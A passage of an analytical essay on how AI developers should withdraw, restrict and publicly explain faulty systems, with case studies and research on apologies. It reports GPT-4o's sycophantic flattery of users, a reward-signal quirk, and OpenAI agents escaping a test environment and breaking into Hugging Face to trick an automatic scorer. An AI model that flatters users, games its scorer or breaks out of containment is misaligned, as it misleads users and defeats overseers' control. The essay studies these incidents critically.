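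Someone outside the laboratory may also have found the fault already. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier Sydney in India. If the post was genuine, public testing had revealed the fault and Microsoft had failed to act on it.

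A separate argument for early release is that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI has defended gradual release on these grounds, and Scott came close to making the same argument when he told Roose, "I'm glad it's happening out in the open." People who have seen a chatbot declare its love for a journalist may well be more careful with the next one. This argument supports letting people meet weak systems before strong ones, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, since people can learn about a fault from a published account without experiencing it themselves.

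### The public as test subjects

The objection to testing this way is that the company gets free labour from people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told NPR that Microsoft's launch was "not a responsible way to release a product" that would reach so many people. Gary Marcus, reacting to the post from India, asked whether Microsoft had known in November "how crazy this thing could get" and gone ahead anyway.

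Microsoft has a partial answer, because Bing's testers had joined a waiting list and signed in to an account, and they got a free service in return. They had consented more than Tay's audience on Twitter did. But people can only consent to risks they know about, and Mehdi said that Microsoft itself hadn't expected hours-long personal conversations. The testers also can't consent for outsiders, such as someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime.

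Narayanan acknowledged that a company that tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may lose to a faster competitor. This explains why companies hurry, but it doesn't reduce the risk to users.

Drug companies also test their products on people, but under stricter rules. *Deployment Corrections* cites three companies that paused trials of Covid-19 treatments or vaccines after participants fell ill. In such trials, a safety board investigates and recommends whether to restart, and regulators review its advice. With Bing, Microsoft alone decided what would count as a reason to stop. Medical rules are a reasonable model for a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, though they would be excessive for one that plans holidays.

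Releasing the system in stages answers part of the objection. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations. If 1,000 volunteers hold ten conversations each, the fault has a 63% chance of appearing and will affect one conversation on average. If the developer instead starts with a million people who hold ten conversations each, the fault will affect about 1,000 conversations. Bing's preview was a stage of this kind, but a very large one, with around a million testers. Staged release is also less likely to catch rare faults and faults that mainly affect people unlike the early volunteers.

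### A decision rule

A developer can compare its options by estimating the harm each would prevent and subtracting what people would lose:

net benefit per day = r × (N × f × s) − c

N is the number of outputs a day, which stands in for the number of people exposed. f is the failure rate, and s is the severity, or average harm, of one bad output. r is the share of the harm that the action prevents, and c is the daily loss to people who rely on the service. Leaving the system running scores zero.

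Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a million answers a day and that each wrong answer about drug doses does $5,000 of harm on average. Blocking all questions about drugs would prevent 90% of the harm but deprive users of good answers worth $20,000 a day. Withdrawing the chatbot would prevent all of the harm but deprive users of good answers worth $300,000 a day.

| Action | Net benefit if 1 answer in 100,000 is dangerous | Net benefit if 1 in 1,000 is |
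|---|---|---|
| Leave running | $0 | $0 |
| Block drug questions | $25,000 | $4.48 million |
| Withdraw | −$250,000 | $4.7 million |

Restricting the chatbot is better than withdrawing it if fewer than about one answer in 1,800 is dangerous. Above that rate, the 10% of harm that the restriction misses outweighs the loss of the chatbot.

The formula leaves out that a developer can restore a chatbot after withdrawing it, while some harms from leaving it running, such as a patient's death, are permanent. When the harm is severe and permanent, the developer should therefore assume the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence rather than wait for a better estimate.

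The developer should take the narrowest action that will stop most of the harm and can take effect at once. If there isn't one, it should withdraw the feature or the whole system, unless people would suffer more from losing it than from the fault. It should restore access when tests for that fault show that the remaining harm is smaller than the harm from withholding access.

Nobody will have good estimates of all these quantities on the first day, and the developer isn't a neutral judge of them. It loses revenue if it withdraws a system, while other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't. *Deployment Corrections* warns that companies may become less willing to pull models as more customers depend on them, and notes that few users depended on Tay or Galactica. It recommends deciding in advance which findings will trigger action and who can order it. The cost c should count only what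 users and customers lose, not a fall in the developer's share price.

### Bing and Gemini under the rule

| | Bing chat | Gemini images of people |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mostly mild distress, possibly worse for a vulnerable user | Offence and false pictures of history |
| Reversible? | Usually | Usually |
| Failure rate | Low overall, apparently much higher in long personal chats | Unknown, but apparently high for some historical requests |
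| People exposed | About a million testers | Users of a public app, number unknown |
| Narrower fix | A cap on chat length | No reliable one ready |
| Cost to users | Loss of long chats | Loss of a feature three weeks old |

Under this rule, capping the length of Bing's chats was better than withdrawing it, so Microsoft chose well in the end. But it should have launched with the cap. Nobody relied on long chats before the launch, so users would have lost almost nothing, and Microsoft could have raised the limit as testing progressed. If there had been a credible report that Bing had encouraged someone to harm themselves, Microsoft should have switched off the chat feature until it understood why.

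The right response is less clear for Gemini. Google could have tried to block historical requests, but a misspelling had already got past one of its filters, and Google had no earlier version of the feature worth restoring. Pausing images of people removed the fault and left the rest of Gemini working, so it was a reasonable choice for the first few weeks. A six-month pause is harder to justify because the pictures were mostly offensive or silly, although users could use other image generators in the meantime and probably didn't lose much.

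The rule supports a much firmer answer for the sexualised images of real people that Grok produced in January 2026. The harm is severe, and victims can't undo it once the images spread. xAI would have been justified in disabling edits to photographs of real people at the first confirmed case, before it knew how often Grok produced such images.

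## What should a developer's explanation contain?

After restricting or repairing a system, a developer still has to explain what went wrong. Software engineers and air-accident investigators have written such explanations for decades, and both have come to include much the same information.

### Crash reports

Under international aviation rules, investigators are supposed to look for causes in order to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. They should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The final report covers the history of the flight, the causes, and recommendations for preventing a repeat.

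Investigators have practical reasons to avoid scapegoats. If a pilot misread a badly designed dial, firing the pilot doesn't fix the dial, and the next pilot could misread it too. People who expect punishment also tend to hide what they know. A useful report explains why the mistake was easy to make and why no check caught it.

Software companies publish similar reports, called postmortems, after large outages. Willison quotes Google Cloud's postmortem from June 2025. A policy change with blank fields reached code that couldn't handle them, and the program crashed repeatedly around the world. Naming the person who left the fields blank would have added nothing useful, because the program would have crashed whoever had done it.

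Faults in language models can be harder to explain than faults in other software. Engineers can usually repeat a software crash until they find the faulty line, but a fault from training lies somewhere in billions of numbers, and the developer may find only a probable cause. The developer should therefore say how sure it is. It should also say whom the fault affected, since people who received bad advice may not know that it was bad. Each remedy needs a date and a later check so that people can tell whether the developer carried it out.

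### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of helping them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

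OpenAI explained itself twice. The first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out in late April and was brief. OpenAI said it had restored the earlier version and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised better training, more tests, more trials with users and a choice of personalities. It didn't explain how the update had passed its tests or say whether anyone had raised doubts.

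The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gave much more detail. The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

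An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer higher than a flattering one, but users prefer the flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Combined, thumbs weighted 20% | Combined, thumbs weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Once the thumbs signal gets more than about 43% of the weight, training starts to favour flattery, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used or say what its main signal measures.

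### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's skill and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It had also run safety tests, but these mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

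The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn.

Experienced staff also try each model informally before launch. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, though their complaints were more about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the test had liked it, and later wrote that launching was "the wrong call".

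By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

In the second post, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception, even when the only evidence was staff judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

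### What critics made of the two posts

The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) compared the second to a good outage postmortem in a note of the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the staff who had tried the model.

He may be right, but OpenAI left out how often its testers say that an update feels slightly off, and readers would need that number to judge. If testers say it about half of all updates, and most of those turn out fine, their doubts about this one were weak evidence. If they rarely say it, launching was a much worse decision.

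Georgetown Law was less satisfied, writing three months later that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. It asked who had approved the update, what score the update had needed to pass, and whether OpenAI had told users that they had received answers of a kind it now considered a safety concern. The last question seems the most important, because someone who stopped taking medication with ChatGPT's encouragement wouldn't have learned from a rollback that the encouragement was a fault.

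They also quote Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI did not list this as a cause in either of its posts. Their suggestion that departures from OpenAI's safety teams contributed is weaker, because they offer no evidence connecting the departures to this update.

### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

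OpenAI kept at least two of its promises. Its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included results from a sycophancy test, although publishing them doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI also let users choose between personalities, which led to another fault in the reward signals.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless quirk. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually found that a reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The habit then spread to answers that didn't use that personality.

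This is a better causal explanation than the one for sycophancy, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words and measured which ones the reward signal scored higher. The case also shows that an unexpected effect of a reward signal could still get through testing more than six months after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI was already training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. That model had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it.

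### Grok, May 2025

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has long argued that such a genocide took place, but a South African court and experts have rejected the claim (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*).

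Two days later xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal guidelines and restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

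This comes close to a scapegoat explanation. xAI blamed one person, whom it didn't name, and didn't explain why that person could get around the review process. The company should have known about the weakness, because in February an engineer had told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee then too. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote, in a tweet he later deleted, that the employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

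A developer can also use an unexplained change to excuse other faults. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that when Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, xAI attributed that to the same modification. Outsiders couldn't judge that claim without seeing the altered wording.

### Grok, July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". X suspended Grok's public replies that evening. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

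xAI's full explanation came at the end of the week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. The company apologised "deeply" and reported that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Engineers ran ablations, meaning that they removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, and identified three lines as the main culprits. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI found that these lines led Grok to echo and strengthen any hate speech already in the thread. It removed the old code, "refactored the entire system" and published the new prompt.

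This explanation was much more informative than the May statement, and the mechanism is plausible, since language models tend to match the tone of their input. But several parts are hard to reconcile with what outsiders could see.

xAI's main transparency measure after May was publishing its prompts, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the public record didn't include the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI now blamed. The published line about politically incorrect claims is not among the three that xAI blamed. xAI may have tested that line and found it harmless, but it should have told readers so.

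xAI also didn't explain an apparent delay in its response. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said it noticed the problem "on the morning of July 8", so if that also meant Pacific time, Grok went on posting for at least three hours after the company knew.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston denied that users had simply manipulated Grok, and called the company's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. xAI's account only partly explains these references, because Grok could copy a hateful tone only from a thread that was already hateful.

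Similar faults came back within months. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, and AP (2025) reported that the French government was taking action. Grok later posted a correction. French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to cover this post and the sexual images Grok had produced, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*. The November post may have had a different cause, so it doesn't prove the July explanation false, but it does show that removing the three lines was not enough to prevent similar faults.

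### Two accounts from 2026

The fullest account that a major developer published in 2026 is OpenAI's report on a break-in by its own models, a more serious failure than embarrassing text. In July, several OpenAI models running as agents in an internal test of hacking skill escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

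OpenAI's report is unflattering to the company. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had broken in until about a week later. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and by the next day the company had evidence that its own agents were responsible. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

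In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test. The outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, corrected this after reading about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

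OpenAI asked the two groups to limit their review to 7 to 13 July, so they could not assess its slow response in the days that followed. OpenAI's own report also leaves out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, which Forlini considers a notable omission.

A closer match to the GPT-4o and Grok cases is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, because it deals with the outputs of a product in public use. Users of Claude Code, a programming tool, had complained for weeks that it was getting worse. Anthropic traced this to three changes:

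- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a strict word limit to the system prompt. It removed the limit on 20 April, after a broader test showed a 3% drop in performance.

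Anthropic explained that it had taken so long because the changes affected different users at different times and two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from its staff. It promised to test every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the public version. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits, a small form of compensation.

Fortune (2026) reports that several users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies, which the post doesn't discuss. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, wrote that the complaints had turned out to be "grounded in real problems". Anthropic had written in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults in August and September 2025, that early complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It gave nearly the same reason in April 2026, without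 mentioning the earlier case or explaining why it still couldn't tell the two apart.

### The accounts compared

A score of 2 means the developer covered the item without an important gap, 1 means it covered part of the item, and 0 means it gave little or nothing. "Follow-up" means a promise of a further report or a way for outsiders to check the remedy. The Hugging Face column combines OpenAI's July notice and August report, and relies on Forlini's description of the August report.

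| | GPT-4o, first post | GPT-4o, second post | Grok, May | Grok, July | Claude Code | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Missed warning | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| People affected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Remedy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Remaining uncertainty | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Follow-up | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
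| Total | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 12 |

These totals are rough judgements, and another reader could easily score any explanation a point or two higher or lower. The difference between 11 and 12 is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between OpenAI's two posts on GPT-4o is too large to be explained this way.

Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code faults is the only one to score 2 for cause, partly because those faults were easier to explain. Anthropic could point to a setting, a bug and a sentence in a prompt, whereas OpenAI had to work out how several training signals had interacted. The second GPT-4o post loses a point for cause because it doesn't address the system message that McLaughlin mentioned. xAI's July account loses one because it leaves out the published instruction and the unprompted replies.

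None of the accounts of faulty outputs gives the number of people affected. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many had used the faulty version, though it could presumably have counted them.

An account can also score high and be false, because most of these items rely on the developer's word. Outsiders could contradict the developers only where they had independent evidence, such as Willison's copy of the prompt history or METR and Redwood's transcripts.

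### Would a full account invite lawsuits?

In its second post about GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted that it had launched despite doubts raised by staff. A company's lawyers have good reason to dislike such an admission, because it is close to what a plaintiff alleging negligence would want to prove. Disclosing a missed warning creates the most legal risk, even though it is the most useful part of an explanation for preventing a repeat.

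United States law partly solves this problem for aviation by barring the accident board's report from evidence in suits for damages. AI developers have no such protection. The federal rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a company's later repairs to prove negligence, but courts have often admitted the internal investigations that led to the repairs.

Still, silence protects a company less than it seems to. If someone sues, a court can order the company to hand over internal documents, as happened with 20 million ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case. A developer can also state facts without drawing legal conclusions. It can say that some testers thought the model felt off and that it released the model, which would probably become public anyway, and let a court decide whether that was negligent. The objection justifies careful wording, and perhaps a law like aviation's,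 but it doesn't justify the first GPT-4o post, which left out even the dates.

### Would it help people who want to misuse the system?

This worry applies to only some faults. Nobody could do much harm by knowing that thumbs-up ratings had made ChatGPT flattering. Microsoft also protected nobody by staying silent about Tay's "repeat after me" game, because trolls had already spread the trick on 4chan.

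Publishing details of an unfixed weakness is a serious worry, but a developer can delay the dangerous details and publish the rest. In its July notice, OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, but did not name the software. OpenAI had reported the flaw to the vendor, and it published the software's name a week later.

### What if the facts aren't known yet?

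Early explanations are often wrong. OpenAI misdescribed its agents' motive in July 2026, and Musk's remark about compliance left out the code update that xAI later blamed. But if a company waits until it is certain, users stay exposed and have only other people's guesses about what happened.

The solution is to publish twice, as in aviation. The first notice should cover only what the developer knows and what users need. On Monday 28 April 2025, OpenAI could have told everyone who had used ChatGPT since Thursday that an update had made it too agreeable and that an earlier version was being restored. It could have warned them to be careful with any encouragement they had received about medication or other serious decisions, said that it did not yet know the cause, and given a date for a full account. None of this would have required an investigation, an admission of negligence or any detail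 that an abuser could use.

The full account can then correct the notice. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that OpenAI's changes to its story in July 2026 were not a failure of public reporting, because OpenAI dated them and left the earlier text in place. Changing the claims silently would have been a failure. This seems right, and correcting claims openly also makes it safer for a developer to publish early.

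The main risk of a first notice is that the developer never follows it up. Public attention fades within days, and a company that has already apologised gains little by publishing an awkward report. In July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's short updates with the 23 pages that Hugging Face, the victim, had already produced. OpenAI had promised its own report only "in the coming weeks". It published the report 36 days after the first notice, which is reasonable for an investigation of that size, but it had set no date by which anyone could have called the report late.

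## Do apologies, excuses and denials work?

A good account of an incident should help prevent the next failure. Companies also want their public statements to protect their reputations, and nearly all the research on apologies, excuses and denials measures only the effect on reputation. When researchers conclude that a response works, they usually mean that people thought better of the company after reading it. A response can improve a company's reputation without making anyone safer, and the reverse is also possible.

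### Matching the response to the blame

The leading theory in crisis communication is situational crisis communication theory, which Timothy Coombs developed in the 2000s. Choi (2024), in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, describes it in detail before testing it on an AI failure. Coombs argues that people who hear about a crisis look for someone to blame, and that the more responsible they think an organisation was, the more its reputation suffers. He therefore advises organisations to work out how much people blame them and choose a response to match.

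| How people see the company | Typical crisis | Recommended response | Example after an AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a victim | False rumour, product tampering | Deny | Google said that many AI Overviews screenshots were forged |
| As the cause of an accident | Technical error | Diminish | Microsoft said that very long chats confused Bing |
| As guilty of something preventable | Human error, misconduct | Rebuild | Microsoft took "full responsibility" for not foreseeing the attack on Tay |

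A company can deny a crisis by saying that nothing happened, attacking its accuser or blaming an outsider. It can diminish a crisis by admitting the problem but saying that it meant no harm, couldn't control the cause or did little damage. Google took the last approach when it called the bad AI Overviews uncommon. A company can rebuild by accepting responsibility and asking for forgiveness, or by compensating the people it harmed. It can also remind people of its past good works while doing any of these.

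The matching rule depends on what people believe about the company, and those beliefs may be false. Followed on its own, the rule would let a negligent company deny everything as long as the public saw it as a victim.

### Whose fault is an AI failure?

Tay is hard to place in one row of the table. Trolls attacked the bot, so Microsoft was partly a victim. The "repeat after me" game could count as a technical fault, but releasing a bot that learned from strangers on Twitter looks more like a preventable mistake. Microsoft's apology drew on more than one row, since it described a coordinated attack and accepted responsibility.

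Choi argues that AI failures are often ambiguous in this way, because the same failure can look like a malfunction or a bad decision by the people who designed or supervised the system. There are also more parties to blame. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) list the company using a chatbot, the software's developer, the chatbot itself and its users. They showed 58 Americans a newspaper report that gave arguments for blaming each of the four, and the readers disagreed about who was responsible.

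Somebody can still be responsible when readers disagree. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) point out that, as with harm from AI, investigators can rarely trace every cause of a plane crash or a drug's side effects, but can still hold people responsible for decisions about design and use. They discuss a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that allegedly denied patients necessary care. The families suing say the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made the decisions. Someone can judge that dispute by finding out what the company knew and who made the decisions, without knowing how the algorithm reached any particular result.

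Killoran and Park warn that blaming "the algorithm" can shield executives and engineers, but they also think companies can learn from how people blame AI. If people mostly complain that they don't understand a system, its developer has probably explained it badly. If they complain that it overruled them, somebody may have given it too much authority. Moral outrage suggests that the system broke a widely shared rule. This proposal comes from an opinion article and is untested, but it seems more useful to a developer than counting angry posts.

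### Blaming the user

In *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, Prahl and Goh (2021) examined 23 AI failures, what the companies said about them, and the media coverage that followed. They found that several of the standard responses can be effective, while others tend to be unsuccessful. They also noticed companies softening a crisis by exploiting uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system.

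Comparing real cases has the advantage that the companies had something at stake, but it is hard to separate the effect of a response from the effect of the failure. If companies apologise mainly for serious failures, apologies will tend to coincide with bad coverage even if they help. Coombs lists ten tactics, so 23 cases also include very few examples of each.

In one form of this strategy, a company blames an AI failure on the public's misuse of the technology. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues credit Prahl and Goh with naming this "mirroring". Yann LeCun's complaint that people had been "casually misusing" Galactica is a fairly clear example. But mirroring can be truthful when a user did provoke the output.

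In their second study, 586 Americans read a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or consumers. Each participant then read a response in which the airline blamed consumers, with or without expressing empathy for them. The table gives the airline's average reputation afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Whom the news story blamed | Response with empathy | Response without empathy |
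|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| Airline, chatbot or developer | 4.29 | 3.46 |

The airline did worst when it coldly blamed its customers for something that the news had blamed on someone else. Adding empathy removed the difference between the news stories. (The paper first describes the comparison as the airline against everyone else, but its results and conclusion set consumers apart.)

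Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that empathetic mirroring can significantly reduce damage to a company's reputation, but they compared it only with mirroring without empathy. Every participant read a response that blamed consumers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the airline would have done better to apologise or say nothing, and it doesn't justify blaming users.

Apologizing while blaming someone else may also backfire. *Why scapegoating can ruin an apology*, a South Korean study that isn't about AI, separates a company's responsibility for a crisis from its responsibility to communicate properly about it. On this view, customers can find an apology inappropriate even when they don't think the company caused the crisis.

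### A biased hiring tool

Choi's two experiments compare apologies, excuses and denials from an invented company whose AI recruiting tool favoured male candidates. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* reports that in her first paper, denial was the least effective response, and apology and excuse did not differ significantly. Choi took this to mean that acknowledging the problem was what mattered.

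In her dissertation, she tested the responses again with 532 people in the United States. She had recruited 656 through the survey site Prolific and excluded 124 who failed attention and understanding checks. Participants first read a description of the company, Hexxa, and rated it. They then read about the biased tool and one of nine statements from Hexxa, and rated the company again.

Each statement combined one of three responses with one of three levels of what Choi calls ethics of care, meaning concern for the people affected and for the company's relationship with them. In the denial, Hexxa said it had built the tool only for research and had never used it to judge applicants. (Amazon had said something similar in 2018, when reporters revealed that it had built a biased hiring tool.) In the excuse, Hexxa said the bias was unintended and came from outside data. The apology included a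 promise to correct the tool. The table gives Hexxa's average reputation after the statement, again out of 7.

| Response | No care message | Low care | High care | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 | 3.83 |
| Excuse | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 | 4.15 |
| Apology | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 | 5.02 |

Overall, people rated Hexxa's reputation 1.18 points higher after an apology than after a denial. That is about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a single short statement. They rated it 0.86 points higher after an apology than after an excuse, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings after an excuse and after a denial did not differ significantly. The type of response accounted for about 10% of the variation in the ratings.

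Participants also rated their relationship with Hexxa and their willingness to praise or recommend it. Apology scored highest on both, but its advantage depended heavily on including a care message. Without one, apology scored 4.23 for the relationship and denial scored 4.00, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.147, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time).

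### What else was in the apology?

The result is harder to interpret because every version of the apology also said that Hexxa was stopping use of the tool and bringing in outside experts to correct it, and the excuse didn't mention either step. Participants may have been rewarding Hexxa for taking the tool out of use, so we can't tell how well an apology alone would have done.

The care messages have a similar problem. At the high level of care, Hexxa promised another $2 million for diversity and inclusion and a research project with the University of Pennsylvania, which goes well beyond a caring tone. The message was also strange when combined with the denial, because Hexxa was promising to make amends to the victims of something it said had never happened. This may be why the message didn't make the denial more effective.

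The wording of the excuse also changed. In the version without a care message, Hexxa added that "small issues such as an AI mistake on a gender bias" might happen occasionally, which the other two versions left out. Some of the rise from 3.66 to 4.36 could therefore have come from removing this dismissive sentence rather than from adding concern.

A fair test would have Hexxa stop using the tool in every condition and vary only whether it apologised, made an excuse or denied responsibility. A second test could keep the apology the same and vary the action.

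### Why did the two experiments differ?

Choi's two results may be compatible. The first experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference as statistically significant, and PR Daily doesn't give its size. In the dissertation, apology scored 0.46 points higher than excuse at the low level of care, with about 60 people in each group. If that were the true difference, an experiment with groups of that size would fail to detect it about half the time.

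The care messages probably matter too. At the high level of care, apology led excuse by 1.49 points, which accounts for much of apology's overall advantage. If the first paper used a weaker care message, we would expect a smaller gap. The dissertation is the better evidence because its full statements and statistics are available, but it supports apologizing with expensive promises more strongly than apologizing alone.

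Both experiments found that denial did badly, but neither shows that a company should apologise for something it didn't do. Participants could not check whether Hexxa's denial was true. Choi told PR Daily that denial could be appropriate for a company facing a false accusation. Google would have been wrong to apologise for the forged screenshots.

### Would people who forgive still want regulation?

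A company that wins forgiveness may still face new rules. *Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026) reports a survey of 705 people about harm, such as discrimination, from companies' use of AI. People's judgements of whether the company had acted intentionally, had been negligent and was accountable predicted how much anger and empathy they felt. These feelings in turn predicted both their forgiveness of the company and their demand for regulation.

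The survey concludes that people try to repair their relationship with the company and also want better governance of AI. This makes sense, because a customer can accept that a company is sorry and still doubt that its competitors will be more careful. But a survey of this kind can show that attitudes go together without showing that one caused another. People who already wanted regulation might also have been readier to see the company as negligent.

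### Damage to other companies

One company's failure can also make people suspicious of others. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, call this guilt by association and give two conditions for it. The failing company has to remind people of the other company, for instance because both are in the same industry, come from the same country or advertise their use of AI. The failure also has to look like a symptom of a problem the whole group shares.

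AI makes the second condition easier to meet because people tend to think AI systems are alike. Wang and Laufer give the example of Sports Illustrated, which published AI-generated articles under invented authors' names in 2023. Other media companies that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, then came under scrutiny. Similarly, after a Cruise self-driving car injured a pedestrian, people became more distrustful of self-driving cars in general. These examples show that spillover is plausible but don't measure it.

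De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, also reports that people lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, and that they blame companies more when they overstate what their AI can do. The second finding fits the reaction to Galactica. But ChatGPT succeeded soon after Galactica was withdrawn, so distrust doesn't always spread. A rival can even benefit if investors or customers decide that it is ahead.

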